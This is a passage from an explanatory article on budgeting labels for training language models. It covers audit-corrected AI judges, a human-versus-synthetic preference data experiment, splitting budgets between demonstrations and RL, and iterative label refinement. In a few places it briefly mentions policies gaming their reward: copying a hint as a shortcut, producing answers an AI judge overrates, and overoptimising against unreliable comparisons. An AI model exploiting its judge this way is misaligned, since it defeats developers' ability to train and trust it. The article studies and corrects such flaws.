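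That is an impressive result for a quarter of the labels, but the task was easy to audit because it had one obvious shortcut, copying the hint, which a few audits could expose. A verifier with many rare, unrelated faults would need wider coverage, and the main theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error.

### A judge for every rollout and an audit for a few

Random audits can also correct a judge's average error without identifying its causes. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 2,000 answers. Experts check a random 80 and find that 48 are correct, while the judge accepted 56. The judge's acceptance rate was ten points too high on this sample, so the best estimate of the share correct among all 2,000 answers is 60%.

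Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) cites it alongside older work on control variates, which are quantities that are easy to measure and help estimate one that is harder to measure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, with an AI judge, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

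The same correction works for a policy gradient. Let $h_i$ be the gradient estimate from rollout $i$ with the judge's label, and $g_i$ the estimate from the same rollout with an expensive label. The judge alone scores $n$ rollouts, and another $m$ random rollouts get both labels. The combined estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (g_j - h_j)$$

Its average is $\mathbb{E}[h] + \mathbb{E}[g] - \mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}[g]$, the gradient that expensive labels would give. The judge's bias cancels because it is added once and subtracted once, but a bias in the expensive labels would remain.

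The two averages come from different rollouts, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat g] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[h]}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}[g-h]}{m}$$

Suppose the budget is $100, an expensive label costs $1, and a judge's label costs $0.01. The gradient estimate from one rollout has a variance of 1 with either label, and the difference between the two estimates has a variance of 0.2.

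| Plan for $100 | Variance | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rollouts with expensive labels | 0.0100 | None |
| 10,000 rollouts with the judge's labels | 0.0001 | Remains in full |
| 1,920 judged rollouts and 80 with both labels | 0.0030 | Removed |

Matching the combined plan with expensive labels alone would cost about $330. The judge alone would have a smaller average squared error only if its squared bias were below about 0.003.

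With a poor judge, this estimate can be worse than one made without a judge. If the two gradient estimates were unrelated, their difference would have a variance of 2, and the combined plan's variance would be 0.026. Multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$ in both averages solves this. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains that any fixed weight leaves such an estimate unbiased. The best weight is the covariance between the cheap and expensive values divided by the variance of the cheap ones, which is 0.9 for the judge in the table and zero for a judge whose values are unrelated to the expensive ones.

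With the best weight, and with the judge's average taken over all $N$ rollouts, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}[g]\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{m} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

for a single parameter, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $g$ and $h$. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2022) gives the factor $1-\rho^2$ for the case in which cheap data is plentiful. A correlation of 0.9 can remove up to 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 can remove only 25%.

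The example treats rollouts as free. If they cost money, minimising this variance for a fixed budget gives the best share to audit:

$$\frac{m}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2} \cdot \frac{\text{cost of a rollout and its judge label}}{\text{cost of an expensive label}}}$$

or all of them if the result is above 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the best share is about 5% when rollouts are free and 49% when a rollout costs $1. Expensive rollouts thus favour accurate labels here too, as they did when every rollout got the same kind of label.

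*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with REINFORCE on simulated robots. The method combines a few rollouts from an accurate environment with many from an inaccurate one that takes less compute to run. When the two environments were not too different, this consistently beat training on the accurate rollouts alone. When the inaccurate data was harmful, the method's performance fell less than that of the alternatives tested.

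The method could remain effective even when the less accurate environment's reward was the negative of the true one. In the same way, a negative weight can make a reliably wrong judge as useful as a reliably right one. Liu and colleagues had to make rollouts from the two environments resemble each other. This is easier with reward labels, since a judge and an expert can score the same text. But the experiments did not include language models, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

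GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which again introduces bias, as *PAIR* (2026) notes for a related correction. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem. Another option is to audit whole groups, compute the GRPO update once with each kind of label, and average the differences between the updates. Before clipping, this gives an unbiased estimate of the update that GRPO would make if all the labels were expensive ones.

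### Audits that are not random

A developer may want to audit suspicious rollouts more often than others. The correction must then be weighted, because suspicious rollouts are not typical. If all the judge's mistakes in the 1,000-rollout example are false acceptances, the judge is 16 points too generous overall. An expert who checked only the uncertain rollouts and treated them as typical would estimate the error at 40 points.

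If rollout $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of an audit, dividing its correction by $\pi_i$ removes this distortion:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(g_i - h_i)\right]$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 for an audited rollout and 0 otherwise. The average of $\xi_i/\pi_i$ is 1, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires every rollout to have some chance of an audit, including those about which the judge is confident.

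For a fixed number of audits that all cost the same, the variance is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of the expected squared correction. If all rollouts affect the policy gradient equally, the uncertain rollouts in the example should be audited only twice as often as the confident ones, since $\sqrt{0.4/0.1} = 2$. The table shows how much variance auditing adds to the estimate of the judge's overall error, for about 200 audits.

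| Uncertain rollouts audited | Confident rollouts audited | Variance relative to a random audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 33% | 17% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.9 |

The best plan is only slightly better than a random audit, and it sends two thirds of the audits to rollouts the judge is confident about. Concentrating the audits on uncertain rollouts makes the estimate almost five times as variable, because each confident mistake then counts 40 times. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reduces this problem by giving the judge a different weight for each pair of models it compares.

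Audits can also differ in price. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a labelling plan that selects expensive comparisons less often. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes work by Gligorić and colleagues that uses a language model's stated confidence to decide what people should label. If the labels are weighted correctly, the model's misplaced confidence does not bias the resulting estimate, but it can make it much noisier.

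## What does a fixed budget buy from people and from AI judges?

For the price of one human comparison, a developer can buy thousands of votes from an AI judge. Banerjee and colleagues tested which was the better use of a fixed budget. AI-generated data was much better value at small budgets. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, and only on one of the two tasks.

### The budget experiment

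The team trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. All three had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants. The tasks were giving helpful replies in conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. It uses the same preference formula as RLHF but replaces the reward model's score with

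$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is offline training, because all the pairs exist beforehand and nobody scores the model's new answers.

The human labels for helpfulness came mainly from HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' replies under written guidelines. Those for summaries came mainly from TL;DR, a set of comparisons from OpenAI. An 8-billion-parameter model, playing randomly chosen personas, wrote the synthetic conversations and posts, with two candidate answers for each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the better answer by a majority of 32 votes.

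The team spent between $100 and $1,000 on each source, and also tried spending $13,000 on human data. At their estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. The $13,000 run used 10,000 human pairs, about as many as the $100 synthetic run.

Another AI model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the results by comparing each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers from the human data. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The team ran each setting twice.

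Synthetic data produced most of its gain in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo, it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when spending rose to $1,000, while the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained scores up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

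On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse.

| Spent on human summaries data | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs for the same money | Qwen's win rate with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | 5,200 | 33% |
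| $300 | 230 | 15,500 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 51,500 | 28% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | Not tested | 42% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | 52% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | Not tested | 53% |

It took about $7,800 of human data just to bring Qwen back to its original performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small data set can damage an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it.

The team split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95 to 99% going to human data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better source alone. With the mixtures, Llama's summaries won 52 to 56% of comparisons, a lower share than with either source alone.

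This result covers only mixtures that combine all the data in one training run. For helpfulness, 1% of the money bought 12,700 synthetic pairs, more than the 9,900 human pairs bought with the other 99%. Mallen and Belrose found mixtures useful at medium budgets, but they trained on cheap labels first and accurate ones afterwards. The result also doesn't cover sending people only the cases the AI probably got wrong.

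### Does the test favour synthetic data?

An AI judge supplied the final scores. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* explains that human win rates are unbiased but noisy in small samples, while AI win rates can be biased. With 2,048 prompts, the chance error is about one percentage point, so bias is the greater concern.

That concern is strongest for summaries. The instructions for labelling the synthetic summaries and for scoring the final ones share most criteria, including coverage, accuracy and coherence. Both discount how well a summary captures the writer's tone, though human annotators may value it. The scoring instructions also penalise long summaries. Models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens per summary, compared with 213 for those trained on TL;DR.

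A second AI judge agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of summary comparisons (a kappa of 0.30). The finding that human data never catches up on summaries is therefore less certain than the helpfulness results.

The synthetic conversations also resembled the test, because the team modelled them on the Anthropic data that supplied the test prompts and filtered them to a similar length. HelpSteer3 examples are much longer, averaging 1,052 tokens compared with 180. But Anthropic's human pairs, which match the test most closely, did worse than HelpSteer3, so similarity cannot explain the whole result.

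Small human data sets also gave the models very little training. Every run made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so 76 human pairs gave about 10 updates in each stage, compared with about 1,200 for synthetic helpfulness data of the same price. A developer with so few pairs might make more passes, although the model could then memorise them.

The two kinds of data differ in who wrote the answers as well as who judged them. The synthetic answers came from a model already trained as an assistant, and the first stage taught the new models to imitate that model. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying good answers rather than from the AI judge's choices. Having people and an AI judge label the same pairs would separate the two effects.

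The price assumed for human labels could be too high or too low. The conclusions held at every price from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair. But at $0.10, the Skywork team's lowest estimate, 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, and human data would be competitive on helpfulness at a much smaller budget. Comparing HelpSteer3's long conversations, however, may cost more than $1.30 per pair.

Offline training may favour synthetic data too. During online RL, a policy can discover new answers that an AI judge overrates, and DPO gives it fewer chances. A reward model trained on human labels can also score any number of new rollouts, while DPO uses those labels only on the original pairs. But an AI judge can score new rollouts as well, so online training would not necessarily reverse the result. The small generator probably limited the gains from synthetic data, and a stronger one might raise the level at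 which they stop.

The choice of human data made a large difference. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting one comment as better than another if it scored higher despite appearing later. Models trained on SHP did worse than the untrained models in all three families. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a large difference in score did not fix this. If SHP had been the only human source, synthetic data would have looked even better. TL;DR was the only human source for summaries, so a better one might have narrowed the gap between human and synthetic data on that task.

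### High noise and low bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. This means that people's errors are mostly random and an AI judge's are mostly systematic.

As with the cheap, biased labels discussed earlier, AI labels should then be more accurate at small budgets and human labels at large ones. Suppose a human label costs $1.30 and has random error with variance 1. An AI label costs one cent and has the same random error, plus a bias of 0.05 that all AI labels share. For $100, the average of 77 human labels has a typical error of 0.11, while the AI average is off by about 0.05. For $13,000, the human error falls to 0.01 and the AI error stays at 0.05. The two errors are equal at a budget of about $520.

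The helpfulness results have roughly this shape, since the synthetic curves flatten while the HelpSteer3 curves keep rising. The summarisation results fit the rule only if the curves would cross at a budget above those tested. SHP contradicts the rule, because extra data from a biased human source did not help. "Low-bias" fairly describes people who judge the quality the developer cares about, but not every human preference.

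*Limited Preference Data?* gives a mathematical version of the trade-off for a method that generates synthetic pairs from real ones. In *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), the reward model's error is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{kN}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,B_0 N^{-p}$$

where $N$ is the number of real pairs, $k$ is the factor by which synthetic pairs enlarge the data set, and $C$, $B_0$ and $p$ are positive constants. As $k$ grows, the random error in the first term disappears, but the bias in the second approaches $B_0 N^{-p}$. Only more real pairs can reduce it further.

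For example, with $C = 1$, $B_0 = 5$ and $p = 1$, unlimited synthetic data halves the upper limit on the error if there are 100 real pairs, but raises it if there are fewer than 25. But the AI judge in the budget experiment learned nothing from the human pairs, so buying more of them could not reduce its bias.

### From the first AI feedback to current practice

Developers have combined human and AI feedback from the start. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces reinforcement learning from AI feedback to work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They trained their reward model using human feedback on helpfulness and a language model's feedback on harmlessness. In this method, called Constitutional AI, they gave the language model a written list of principles to apply.

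In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels, without considering the difference in price. Lambert describes UltraFeedback, released the same year, as the first prominent synthetic preference data set, and says language models became dependable enough for this work with GPT-4.

AI models have since largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that synthetic preferences work about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) partly on data from other models, and that it pays workers to choose between answers and test its models' safety.

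AI judges now often work from rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all used rubric-like AI scoring in training. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, DeepSeek-V4's developers used a reward model that writes out its judgements. In such a system, people can improve or worsen many labels by writing or editing one rubric.

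Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and adding human data at larger scale. The helpfulness results support this order, provided the developer first tests the human source on a small sample.

### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning?

Labels for RL also share a budget with demonstrations, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on too few demonstrations may produce few answers worth reinforcing, but every demonstration leaves less money for preference or reward labels.

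In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for every way to divide a budget that works nearly as well as the best one. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. Budgets went up to 15,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them. The rest went to DPO in most runs and to GRPO in others.

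A division is near-optimal if its score is within a chosen percentage of the best score. With a tolerance of 10%, near-optimal divisions covered 55 to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The near-optimal range was generally wider for larger models. GRPO showed the same pattern as DPO, with more variation between runs.

However, a 10% tolerance is fairly generous. If the best division gives 80% accuracy, any division that reaches 72% counts as near-optimal. An eight-point loss is larger than the effect of many of the label errors in earlier experiments. The tolerance also allows a bigger loss for a better model, since 10% is four points when the best score is 40% and eight points when it is 80%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the widening and do not conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the division.

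The range of near-optimal ways to divide the budget usually carried over from small models to larger ones, more reliably than the single best division did. The team therefore recommends trying five divisions on the smallest model in a family and choosing the middle of the near-optimal range. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this choice fell within a 5% tolerance for the larger model in 94.3% of cases and within a 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

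A developer could often do well without the small-model runs by splitting the budget evenly between demonstrations and RL labels. Any continuous range that covers more than half of the possible splits includes the even one, so an even split will usually meet the 10% tolerance. The recommended test can also be expensive, because trying both extremes at the full budget requires a full set of demonstrations and a full set of RL labels, twice as much annotation as the final run needs. The test makes more sense for a developer who already has both kinds of data or can generate them cheaply.

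The range usually widened further when demonstrations cost two, five or ten times as much as preference pairs. The team tested this mainly on mathematics, with an assumed price of $0.001 per preference pair. The training data also closely matched the test tasks in every experiment, so the results may not apply to a general-purpose assistant.

A budget can also be spent on either correct answers or comparisons of AI outputs. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) treats unpurchased labels as missing data and learns which kind to buy for each case by minimising the variance of the final estimate. The method is designed for statistical estimation and would need further work before it could be used to train a policy.

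### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

If the people or models providing labels are unreliable, their comparisons may be more useful for improving the demonstrations than for RL. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt tested this in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025) by training larger language models with flawed demonstrations and comparisons from smaller ones. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

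Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well. The larger models became more accurate than the small models that supplied their demonstrations, although they also learned some of the small models' mistakes. DPO then added little or nothing. A small $\beta$ let the model improve when the comparisons were accurate but led to overoptimisation when they were unreliable. A large $\beta$ prevented overoptimisation but kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn its mistakes.

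Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to edit the data:

1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat a memorised mistake.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration where the supervisor prefers the new answer. At most 15% of demonstrations change in a round, starting with the choices in which the supervisor is most confident.
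5. Train a fresh model on the revised data, then repeat the process.

Suppose that for 25% of prompts the demonstration is wrong and the new answer is right, and for 20% the reverse is true. Without the 15% limit, a supervisor who picks the right answer 70% of the time would correct 17.5% of the demonstrations and spoil 6%, a net gain of 11.5 percentage points. If the new answers were much worse than the demonstrations, even a supervisor who is right more than half the time could make the data worse.

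Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks, but its gains over supervised fine-tuning were below ten points. The comparisons were necessary, since performance fell when the team replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking the supervisor to compare them. A bad comparison can change one demonstration, but because each round starts with a fresh model, it does not push the same model further off course every round.

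The team repeated the test with people working under time pressure. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 demonstrations, each of which took a worker one to two minutes to write. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that does not appear on maps, and another later chose the model's correct explanation over it. For each method, workers made 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds, spending 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Label refinement improved the model steadily. DPO improved it slowly with a large $\beta$, and quickly but only briefly with a small one.

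In this test, the limit was 10% per round, so 1,000 comparisons could change at most 100 demonstrations. Two rounds took 17 to 33 hours of work, the same as writing 1,000 more demonstrations. Comparing refinement with writing more demonstrations would show which is the better use of that time.

Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so RL with a separate reward model might make better use of unreliable comparisons. When both demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary. Refinement also depends on the supervisor noticing which answer is better. If people or AI judges consistently prefer a confidently stated mistake, refinement will add that mistake to the training data.
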